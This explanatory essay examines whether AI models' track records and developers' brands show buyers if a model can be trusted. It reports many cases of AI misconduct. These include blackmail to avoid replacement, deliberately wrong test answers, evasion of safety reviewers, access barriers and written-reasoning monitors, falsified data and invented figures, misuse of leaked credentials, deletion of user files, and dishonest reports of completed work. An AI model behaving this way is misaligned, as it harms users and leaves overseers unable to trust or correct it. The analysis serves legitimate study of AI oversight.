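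He gave part of his reasoning in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Most innovation consists of many small advances with an occasional larger one, so he expected AI to improve without sudden leaps and to show concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the old model's record covers most of what the new one can do. A bad tendency then has many chances to appear while it can do little damage.

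Hanson also said in that interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and progress since then has been far faster than that forecast implied. But fast progress can still come in small steps. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, so outsiders could compare models within one summer. A better objection is that a system's opportunities can increase suddenly even when its abilities don't. The accountancy firm's assistant, for example, gains a new way to do harm when the firm lets it file returns.

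Some of the behaviour that people had worried about in theory has appeared early. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when a test led it to believe that another model would replace it. Kovařík and colleagues cite this as behaviour that thought experiments had predicted. Optimists can add that it appeared in a test, in a model with no prospect of taking control of anything.

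METR (2026) made a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in ways that were fairly easy to see. METR found this reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as the model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also took some comfort from the model's clumsiness, but warned that it may soon be impossible to tell whether a lack of evidence of catastrophic misalignment reflects its absence or a very good liar. Both can be right. A model that hides small offences badly would probably hide a large plan badly too, which is a reason to trust the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't justify trusting those of a more capable successor.

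### Models that recognise tests

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, a 2025 Anthropic model, during a biology test. The model had read that a high score would prevent its release, so it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the real test might be of its ethics, and answered correctly. Anyone who saw only the answers would have counted this as honest behaviour.

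Developers now measure how often models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and the results vary widely. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a later comparison, with rates of 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 51% for Astra at its highest setting. The two studies found different rates for GPT-5.5, so the figure depends on the tests as well as the model.

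Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given so much awareness and only three days of testing. This is close to the case in which the buyer multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

Fewer mentions of tests aren't necessarily good news, since a model could notice a test without writing that down. OpenAI tried to check whether awareness explained Astra's good results in a simulation of its employees' coding work. After it excluded every task in which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence of a real improvement, though the check couldn't exclude awareness that the models didn't put into words.

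### Does misbehaviour rise or fall from one model to the next?

Within a few months, model behavior has both worsened and improved from one release to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's measures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
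| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended result in simulated office work, with its usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in a research task run by Apollo | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Mentioned in its reasoning that the coding task might be a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

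Most of these tests deliberately tempt the model and run without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the rates are far higher than customers would see. The gap in serious flags is too large to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

A model can also be flagged less often because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor is an AI system that relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. If the monitor catches 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour, the true count is about 81, and Astra's would be the same if the monitor caught only 42% of its offences. A catch rate that low is unlikely for highly destructive acts, which OpenAI thinks it could usually spot from the actions alone, but more plausible for subtle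 faults, such as doing safety research badly on purpose.

Astra's perfect score on the planted target also failed to carry over to a test someone else designed. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. In some runs it used fake identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know whether Astra would do the same in a real one.

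The trend reversed with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was worse than the previous model in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

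Capability rose three times in a row, while this kind of misbehaviour rose, fell and rose again. A buyer who studied GPT-6 Astra's record in September and expected its successor to be at least as honest would have been wrong within the month. The comparisons are mostly OpenAI's own and cover one company over less than a year, but they suggest that a model's good record is weak evidence about even the next model in the same series.

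### Who found the faults

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, all involving unreleased models or training runs, and a framework for disclosing such cases in future. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. Another model, asked about company earnings, searched public code for passwords exposed by mistake and used one it found. It still could not find the figures, so it made them up. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes an agent that worked out an answer with its own code, then uploaded a file to the public internet to have a source to cite.

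The framework came after outsiders exposed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published an account of about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, and it promised rules on disclosure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

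The table lists who brought the main OpenAI cases of 2025 and 2026 to light.

| Fault | Who found or revealed it | Had customers met it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its instructions | OpenAI, before release | Yes, after release |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | No |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers | No |
| The six cases of 16 September | OpenAI, in training or testing | No |
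| GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty and overreach | OpenAI, in testing | No |
| An agent that got past network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | No |

Customers were the first to expose the misbehaviour in only one of the seven incidents. The list is not a fair sample, because much of it is what OpenAI chose to publish, and it omits faults that nobody has found. It does show that buyers' experience seldom exposed misbehaviour in the most capable models. Many of those models were not for sale. According to Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI says most of the incidents made public involved internal models that it never planned to release.

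Customers suffered most directly in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, reports that in July the model deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent, although OpenAI had warned of the risk. The warning did not prevent the harm, perhaps because few customers read it or because they thought the model was worth the risk.

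Even so, optimists can make a good case from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave up the launch of a more capable product, at some cost, over faults that customers had not yet seen. An agent that wipes databases or lies about its work is a bad product, so a company that expects to keep its customers has a reason to look for such faults before customers find them. Jain described the problem partly as one of product design, since a model that stays strictly within its permissions can give up too easily. But OpenAI cancelled the release after a summer of incidents, under pressure from governments as well as customers, and nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

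Developers have much less commercial reason to find a fault that would appear only in a far more powerful model, because no current customer will ever complain of it. A market could reward a developer for finding such faults only if buyers or investors could see how hard it had looked. OpenAI's disclosures help with that, but the analyst Lian Jye Su told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the process is internal and voluntary. OpenAI itself wrote that decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine.

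Customers unknowingly help OpenAI find breaches of its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI uses AI systems to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and finds that these conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach. Only OpenAI can run this search, so buyers learn nothing from it, although it improves the product.

### What would settle it

The most important number is the share of flawed systems that misbehave early, which researchers could estimate by planting flaws. They would train some models to misbehave only in rare or distant circumstances, mix them with sound ones, and have testers examine them all without knowing which is which. If the testers caught 30 out of 30 planted flaws, the share that escapes detection would probably be below 10%. At 10%, a buyer who initially saw a 20% chance that a system was flawed would lower that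 to about 2.4% after a clean record. The estimate might not carry over to flaws that arise by themselves in training, which could be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Forecasts would test whether one model's record carries over to the next. OpenAI already estimates how often a new model will misbehave by running it on old tasks. If developers published such forecasts before each release and the actual rates afterwards, outsiders could see after five or six models how large the forecasting errors were and whether they grew when a model gained new abilities or powers.

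Bao reports that OpenAI plans to train the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it as a basis for later models. If a retrained version passes the tests that Astra failed, it may have become more honest or only better at passing. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment that ran into a similar problem. Researchers penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and it learned to hide the reasoning but kept the behaviour. The best defence is a test that nobody used in training. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after it had finished training the model. The AI Security Institute's hacking exercise shows why outsiders should build some of these tests.

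Evidence from inside a model could help even when its behaviour can't. Two systems with identical records may still work differently internally, and a method that could detect the difference would change the 4 to 1 odds that remained after a million clean uses. Kovařík and colleagues think such methods would be harder to fool than ordinary tests, but warn that capable systems might learn to fool them too. Reading the model's written reasoning, the method OpenAI relies on most, is becoming less dependable as models get better at controlling what they write and at working without writing anything.

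That warning about written reasoning comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. He calls the fundamental challenge of alignment generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations unlike any it has met. He says there is no satisfactory theory of it, and thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Researchers who used that help would be relying on a model whose behaviour in new situations they were still trying to predict.

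## Does reputation attach to the company or to the model?

A hamburger chain's customers can judge next month's hamburger by last month's, because the recipe rarely changes. The accountancy firm has to distinguish between the track record of the model that answers its questions and the developer's brand, which rests on everything the company has released. In late 2026 developers were replacing their models so often that few models had much of a track record.

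Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026), although Argon had only begun to reach selected users on 30 September. Before that, Google had been releasing smaller models about once a month (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026).

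If the accountancy firm checks 20 answers a month, it checks about 32 in seven weeks. If all 32 are sound, it can rule out a false-answer rate above about 9%, which is the guesser's rate. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need to check 300 answers and find them all sound, which would take fifteen months, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

Users may not know that the model has changed, as with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering. When Google launched an image model in May 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the Gemini app did not make clear which model had produced a picture.

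### How an old record loses its value

Suppose the firm has checked one model thoroughly and is 95% confident that it is an abstainer. The vendor then releases a new version. There is a 70% chance that the new version has the same hidden quality as the old one, and a 30% chance that the vendor has in effect drawn a fresh model from a pool in which half are abstainers. The firm's new confidence should be

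0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

or about 82%. Each further release has the same effect if the firm makes no new checks. The table also shows the most the firm would pay, given that an abstainer is worth $40 per user a month to it and a guesser $15.

| Releases since the firm last checked | Confidence that it has an abstainer | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | $38.75 |
| 1 | 82% | $35.38 |
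| 2 | 72% | $33.01 |
| 3 | 65% | $31.36 |
| 4 | 61% | $30.20 |
| 5 | 58% | $29.39 |

The abstainer's vendor needs $30 to cover its costs, so after five releases it can no longer sell to this firm, even if every version was honest. A buyer who doesn't know about the releases will stay at 95%, which is too trusting.

New checks restore most of the firm's lost confidence if the fault is common. Twenty clean answers after the first release would raise its confidence from 82% to about 96%. If the fault is rare, twenty clean answers hardly help, and the firm's confidence keeps falling.

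The firm's confidence falls towards a level set by the developer's brand, which here means the share of its models that are abstainers. After four releases, the old model's record accounts for only 24% of the firm's belief (0.7⁴) and the brand for the other 76%. If nine in ten of the developer's models were abstainers, the firm's confidence would still be 91%. A good brand is therefore worth most to buyers who cannot check the current model themselves.

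Buyers also get little evidence about the pool. If each release has a 30% chance of being a fresh draw from it, a developer's first ten models give buyers fewer than four independent draws on average.

### One name for many products

A company that sells many products under one name, a practice called umbrella branding, has more to lose when one of them fails. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) treats the established name as a bond, a sum that a seller forfeits if it breaks its word. If the new product turns out badly, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too. Rasmusen (2016) describes some evidence for this, from a study of a company that used its brand name for a new product that failed. Existing customers of the parent brand then bought less.

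Cabral (2007), in *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size*, works out when a shared name keeps a seller honest. Suppose a seller cuts quality in two products, and each independently has a 10% chance per period of a failure that exposes the cut. Under separate names, the seller has a 10% chance of losing each product's customers. Under one name, if buyers abandon both products after any failure, it has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of losing all its customers. If a unit costs $10 to make at high quality and $6 at low quality, and the discount factor is 0.9, sharing a name lowers the minimum price that keeps the seller honest from $14.44 to about $12.34. With ten products under the name, that price falls to about $10.68.

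If buyers always notice cheating, a shared name makes no difference, because a second product doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss. Umbrella branding therefore helps most with faults that are hard to see, which is a reason for optimism about AI. But the calculation assumes the products fail independently. If both run on the same model and a fault shows up in both at once, the chance of exposure is still 10% and the honest price is still $14.44, as with one product.

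A shared name also means that bad luck with one honest product can ruin the other. Cabral finds that very patient sellers do best when they use one name for both products and customers leave only if both fail together. Somewhat less patient sellers may do better with separate names.

*Stretching firm and brand reputation*, an older paper by Cabral, uses the example of Canon, which was known for its cameras when it put its name on photocopiers in the 1970s. Buyers could expect good photocopiers because making them takes similar skills. In Cabral's model, companies with better products are more willing to reuse their name, so buyers can learn something from that choice. They learn nothing this way when a developer gives every model the family name, as Google does with Gemini. Cabral's model also assumes that a company's second product is exactly as good as its first, but whether that holds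 for the hidden quality of AI models is the point in dispute.

### Why a little uncertainty helps

Frequent releases seem to weaken reputation, because care taken with one model earns less trust in the next. But *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) gives a reason to want some turnover. In its model, firms are either competent or inept, only competent firms can choose to work hard, and buyers see only noisy results. Firms occasionally leave, and others take over their names.

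*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky 2024) presents a version in which the firm's competence has a fixed chance of changing each period. If that chance is zero, a firm with a good reputation can eventually relax. If competence is redrawn every period, past results don't affect what buyers expect, so the firm has no reason to work hard. For any chance in between, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard, if effort is cheap enough.

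Suppose, as before, that a careful vendor's product fails in 1% of months and a careless vendor's in 5%. One vendor's last model left buyers certain that the vendor is careful. The vendor then releases a new model, which fails once.

| Chance of a fresh draw at each release | Confidence when the new model arrives | Confidence after one failure | Loss that remains at the following release |
|---|---|---|---|
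| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 10% | 95% | 79% | 14 points |
| 30% | 85% | 53% | 22 points |
| 50% | 75% | 38% | 19 points |
| 100% | 50% | 17% | None |

With these numbers, a failure does the most lasting harm when the chance of a fresh draw is around 30%. A developer that releases models often and carries over much of its method each time could therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than a developer with a single famous model that everybody trusts.

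Renewed doubt among buyers does not guarantee that the firm makes an effort, because the same theory has another equilibrium in which buyers expect no effort and the firm makes none. Renewed doubt also does nothing about faults that buyers never notice.

### What carries over in practice

The best comparable figures are for guessing rates. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis found a 7-point difference between two Google models released four weeks apart, and a 9-point difference between two successive versions of OpenAI's Astra. The gap between the two companies' closest models was about 40 points. Brand was therefore a good guide to guessing that season, but it would have been a bad one over a longer period, since Google had trailed far behind Anthropic a year earlier.

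Brands seem to be a poorer guide to conduct. During 2026, OpenAI's leading models became more likely to overstep their instructions, then less likely, then more likely again. If that is typical, a 30% chance of a fresh draw is too low for this trait, but three changes at one company are weak evidence.

It is also unclear what buyers base their choices on. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, many teams upgraded without changing provider. They may have trusted the brand or wanted to avoid the work of switching. Teams that moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have followed the benchmarks.

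Industry insiders pay attention to benchmarks. In early September 2026, Fortune reported that many were asking whether Google could still catch up, since its flagship model was late and its best available model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google with a post that read "gemini who?" Eight weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. A reputation based on the latest ranking can evidently change within the term of most firms' contracts.

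People who use an app often can't choose the model version. When Google replaced Argon with Neon, users of the Gemini app could accept the new model or leave, so they were relying on the brand. Programmers who pay for access to a named model can choose by version, price or score. No study seems to have separated the effects of brand, version, price and score on these choices.

### Names that a company can sell or drop

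A brand gives its owner a reason to maintain quality only if the owner expects to keep it. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) models firms whose only asset is a name they can sell. If customers can't see names change owners, firms always trade them, and good firms are never the only ones to buy good names. Mailath and Samuelson find that competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and build them up, while inept ones tend to buy either poor reputations or excellent ones that they then run down.

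*Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that buyers may go on trusting a respected name even when they see it sold, so publicity doesn't necessarily stop the trade in names. If a small AI vendor changes hands, its customers should therefore recheck some of its answers, as they would with a new model.

A firm with a bad reputation can also change its name. McDevitt (2010), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a plumbing firm whose number of complaints was one standard deviation above the average was 133% more likely than the average firm to do so. In the model in Vial and Zurita's *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (2013), firms that do poorly leave the market and some return under new names.

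Sellers who change their names after a failure hurt honest newcomers. In an example adapted from Cabral's lecture notes, half of all new sellers are good, a good seller's first product works 95% of the time, and a bad seller's works 60% of the time. If every seller whose first product fails takes a new name, only 43% of the sellers with new names are good, because they include renamed failures as well as real newcomers. Buyers therefore pay less to any seller with an unknown name, including an honest one.

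Frontier developers can distance themselves from a model's bad reputation by retiring its name. They can then tell a customer who had a bad experience with that version, often truthfully, that it no longer exists.

### AI agents that can start afresh

Some AI agents now sell services and take payments under identities of their own. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) asks whether reputation can keep such an agent honest if the agent or the person controlling it can discard the identity and create another. The paper's main example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives agents a public identity and a history of feedback. Anyone can create an identity, and the standard does not tie it to a verified person or company.

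In the model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. The agent can earn fees on that business, or it can steal part of the money clients entrust to it and start again with almost no reputation. An agent with a good reputation therefore gives up more fees if it steals, but it can also steal more money.

Gatta and colleagues' numerical example uses a fee of 6% and lets a dishonest agent take 70%. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9, an agent handling $1,000 per period has future fees worth $600 today, but could steal $700. If starting again under a new name costs it $150, and we ignore what it would earn under that name, it does better to stay honest. Once it handles more than $1,500 per period, it does better to steal. Clients who choose the agent with the best record would then strengthen its incentive to steal by sending it more business.

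This happens when the share the agent can steal is larger than its fee divided by (1 − δ), and when reputation changes slowly. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the future fees are worth $1,200 for every $1,000 handled, and the agent has more reason to be honest as it grows. In this example, the effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.91.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can change the result. Suppose the deposit is 20% of the money the agent handles, and tying it up costs the agent 2% of the deposit per period. With the deposit in place, stealing brings in $500 for every $1,000 handled, while future fees are worth $560, so the agent earns more by staying honest however much money it handles. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work less profitable, and that very large ones could backfire.

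They also find that an agent has more reason to cheat if it can carry on under its old name with a slightly lower rating than if it has to start over with no reputation. Platforms that only lower a dishonest agent's rating may therefore be too lenient.

All of this concerns theft, which the victim notices. If clients don't notice that an agent's tax advice is poor, the agent might keep both its clients and its reputation, so it would not need a new identity. The model also leaves out controllers who run many agents and have them praise one another.

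### Pinning, change logs and retesting

Vendors could make a model's record last longer by letting customers keep one fixed version until they choose to move (version pinning). The accountancy firm could then keep gathering evidence for the fifteen months it needs. But it would miss improvements, including fixes for faults the vendor has since found, and it would have to trust the vendor not to change the pinned model. Pinning also has to end eventually, because few vendors will run old models forever.

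A public change log of what the vendor changed and when is free to the customer. The firm could use it to see when to lower its confidence from 95% to 82% and check again. But the vendor may misjudge which changes matter, as OpenAI did with the flattering update.

A firm can catch common faults fairly quickly by retesting at each release, since it can check twenty answers in a day. Outside testers can spread the cost of testing over many customers, but a certificate doesn't help if it stays valid after the vendor changes the model.

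Testers also change their tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one science test from its index because the best models had saturated it, and added two others. It had delayed updates to keep the index stable during several big launches. On its separate index for coding agents, Carbon fell from 59 in late October to 55 three weeks later, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58. Both fell by four points, so the test probably changed rather than the models. A buyer who compared Neon's 59 in November with Carbon's 59 in October would have seen no progress. A tester has to run the old and new models on the same questions to show what a release changed.

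When a fault is too rare for any retest to catch, buyers must rely on the developer's own testing, and the brand is their only guide to how thorough that testing was.

### What would settle it

Researchers could estimate how likely a new model's quality is to be unrelated to its predecessor's by running the same tests on every model that several developers have released over two or three years, including retired models if the developers agreed. If successive models from the same developer resembled each other much more closely than they resembled rivals' models, buyers would be right to rely on the brand when judging a new model. A developer's models might well be similar in how often they guess but not in how often they overstep instructions, so the tests would have to measure each trait separately.

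Usage data could show whether buyers blame the model or the company for a failure. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files in July 2026, some of those customers presumably stopped using it. Switching to Anthropic or Google rather than to another OpenAI model would suggest that they blamed the company and not just the model.

Prices offer another way to test whether reputation attaches to the model. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, even though the newer model scores five points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Customers who stay with the older model pay 25% more for a lower score. Some will stay because switching is inconvenient, but if many stay once switching is easy, they must value the older model's known record.

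## Who is blamed when several companies supply one AI product?

Customers can punish the right company for a failure only if they know which company caused it. The accountancy firm buys its assistant from one vendor, but that vendor probably rents the model from a second company, and a third may run it. If customers blame the wrong one, the company at fault keeps its reputation and has little reason to improve.

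### One wrong answer, four possible causes

Suppose the assistant tells an accountant that a tax allowance is $12,000, when a new law has cut it to $10,000. The mistake could have begun at any layer of the deployment stack, the chain of companies behind the product.

| Layer | What it supplies | How it could cause the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained model | The model learned the old figure and repeats it |
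| Host | The computers and software that run the model | The host cuts long inputs short, so the page with the new figure never reaches the model |
| Application builder | The tax assistant, with its instructions and document search | The search picks out last year's guide |
| Deploying firm | The accountants' own documents and questions | Nobody uploaded the new guide |

The accountant sees the same wrong figure in every case. She knows the application's name and perhaps the model's, but she has probably never heard of the host.

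One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, runs it and sells applications that use it, though customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have dozens of hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 hosts for one DeepSeek model in late 2025, using data from AI Ping, the service they work for. The hosts differed in speed, in how they reported errors and in how much text they accepted, but their list prices varied less. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can take a suspiciously low price as a sign that a seller may be cutting quality. They get no such sign from a host that cuts quality and charges the usual price.

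### How much blame reaches the right company

Suppose the model causes a failure in 1% of tasks, the host in another 1% and the application in 2%, leaving aside the firm's own mistakes. About 4% of tasks then fail. The application causes half of these failures, and the model and the host cause a quarter each. A user who always blames the model is wrong three times in four. Even a user who knows these rates and always blames the application builder, the most likely cause, is wrong half the time.

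Suppose the host spends money to halve its failures. The total falls from 4% to 3.5%, and a user who blames the model for everything concludes that the model has improved, so the developer gets the credit. If the host instead moves to a cheaper set-up and its failure rate rises to 3%, the total rises to 6% and the developer loses customers.

When customers blame the wrong company, a cheating seller is less likely to lose them, so the price needed to keep it honest rises. In the earlier example, with unit costs of $10 and $6, a price of $12 and a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if a cheat has at least a 22% chance per period of losing its customers. If customers notice every period in which the host cheats but blame the host only a quarter of the time, that chance is 25%, and honesty is still slightly more profitable. If they notice only half of those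 periods, the chance drops to 12.5% and the lowest price that keeps the host honest rises to about $13.56.

The firm could compare two hosts by counting wrong answers, but it would need to check about 1,900 answers from each to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% failure rate from a 6% one. At twenty minutes an answer, that is over 1,200 hours of work.

### When buyers judge a group

Buyers who can't tell suppliers apart tend to judge them together. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations, in a market where buyers see each member's record only imperfectly. Tirole's 1993 working paper explains that the imperfection matters because buyers would ignore the group if they saw every member's conduct perfectly, and members would have no reason to protect the group's name if nobody saw their conduct at all.

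A simplified example shows how sharing a reputation weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten hosts serve the same open-weight model, and each expects future profits worth $18 per unit. Buyers see only how well the model works on average. If one host cheats, it saves $4 per unit, but buyers cut their purchases from all ten hosts by a tenth, so it loses $1.80 in future profits. Every host does better by cheating, whatever the others do, yet if all ten cheat, each loses the full $18. With four hosts, each would lose $4.50 by cheating and would stay honest. With 23, each would lose only about 78 cents.

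A shared name under one owner, such as Google's Gemini, avoids this problem because the owner bears the whole loss. Sharing a name can also help small firms with short records, since buyers see much more of a group than of any one member.

In Tirole's model, a single period in which cheating is unusually profitable can leave a group permanently distrusted. Newcomers who have done nothing wrong inherit the suspicion, find that honesty earns them little, and cheat too. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse this. A careful new host of open-weight models might face the same problem if customers had already decided that such hosts can't be trusted.

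Tirole also describes a solution. A car buyer doesn't know who built her car, but she can punish the manufacturer, which does know and can dismiss a careless worker. An application builder or a model developer could discipline hosts in the same way if it could see what they were doing.

### Two episodes in which Claude seemed to get worse

In August 2025 users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand and blamed three faults in the systems that run the model. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request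 misrouted.

The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that sent the same tasks to Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon might therefore have worked out that the model was not to blame. Most customers use one route, and their complaints pointed to no single cause. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced the root causes on 12 September, over a month after the first fault. Willison praised the detailed explanation but wrote that Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken a "notable hit".

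Similar complaints in the spring of 2026 had their cause one layer up. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its applications:

| Change | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
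| A new instruction told the model to keep its replies short | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

Customers who paid for direct access to the same models were unaffected. The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline in Claude. Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first, either in tests or in its staff's own use, and took over a week to find the cause of the memory bug, although it owned every layer of the product.

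In both episodes, customers who blamed Anthropic had the right company, even if they were wrong about the model. If an independent application builder had made the 2026 changes, some of its users would probably have blamed Claude anyway. InfoQ (2026) quoted one user who objected that Anthropic had changed the instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old ones. A benchmark score describes a model together with its settings and instructions, and a change to either can make the score misleading.

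### The same model from different hosts

Open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because an auditor can download the model and compare its output with a host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. In one test, they asked each host to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each on average, and checked whether the results could plausibly have come from Meta's published version. An audit cost less than $1 and didn't require anyone to judge whether the answers were right.

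Of the 31 services tested in the summer of 2024, 11 failed because they behaved differently from Meta's version. These included all four of Perplexity's, one of which differed from the original about as much as another company's model would. A service that differed was not always worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the four hosts without a failure, but did the work at Stanford.

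A year later, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the same competition mathematics problems at a range of hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports scores from 93.3% at the best hosts to 36.7% at one that served a compressed version. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, which an engineer there attributed to old serving software that ignored the setting for how hard the model should think. Within days, Azure had fixed this and scored 93.3%. Amazon's score fell from 83.3% in the first comparison to 80% in the second.

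*API-TAIL* shows that such checks are still hard in October 2026. Of 36 services offering two open-weight models, 26 appeared to run them normally. The other ten used heavily compressed versions, added instructions of their own or ignored a setting that controls randomness. Honest hosts also differ in many small ways, which a test has to tolerate. When adapted versions of two earlier tests, one of them from Gao and colleagues, tolerated these differences, they never caught a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

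API-TAIL's method detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It failed completely in one, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. The method needs a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it to check whether requests for Claude or GPT-6 really go to those models.

Without such a check, customers blame the company whose name they know. Zhang and colleagues studied shadow resellers, and academic papers that relied on these resellers attribute their results to the official models. A reader who learned from one of these papers that Gemini does badly on medical questions would think badly of Google. Readers could hardly punish the resellers instead, since individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services in the study, and four have already closed.

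### A developer that tests its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has a strong reason to care how well other companies run them, because customers who get poor results from one host may give up on Kimi. It found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell a weak model from a badly run one. Moonshot published tests that anyone can run, covering settings, image input, long mathematical answers and tool use. It also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix problems before launch, and plans a public leaderboard.

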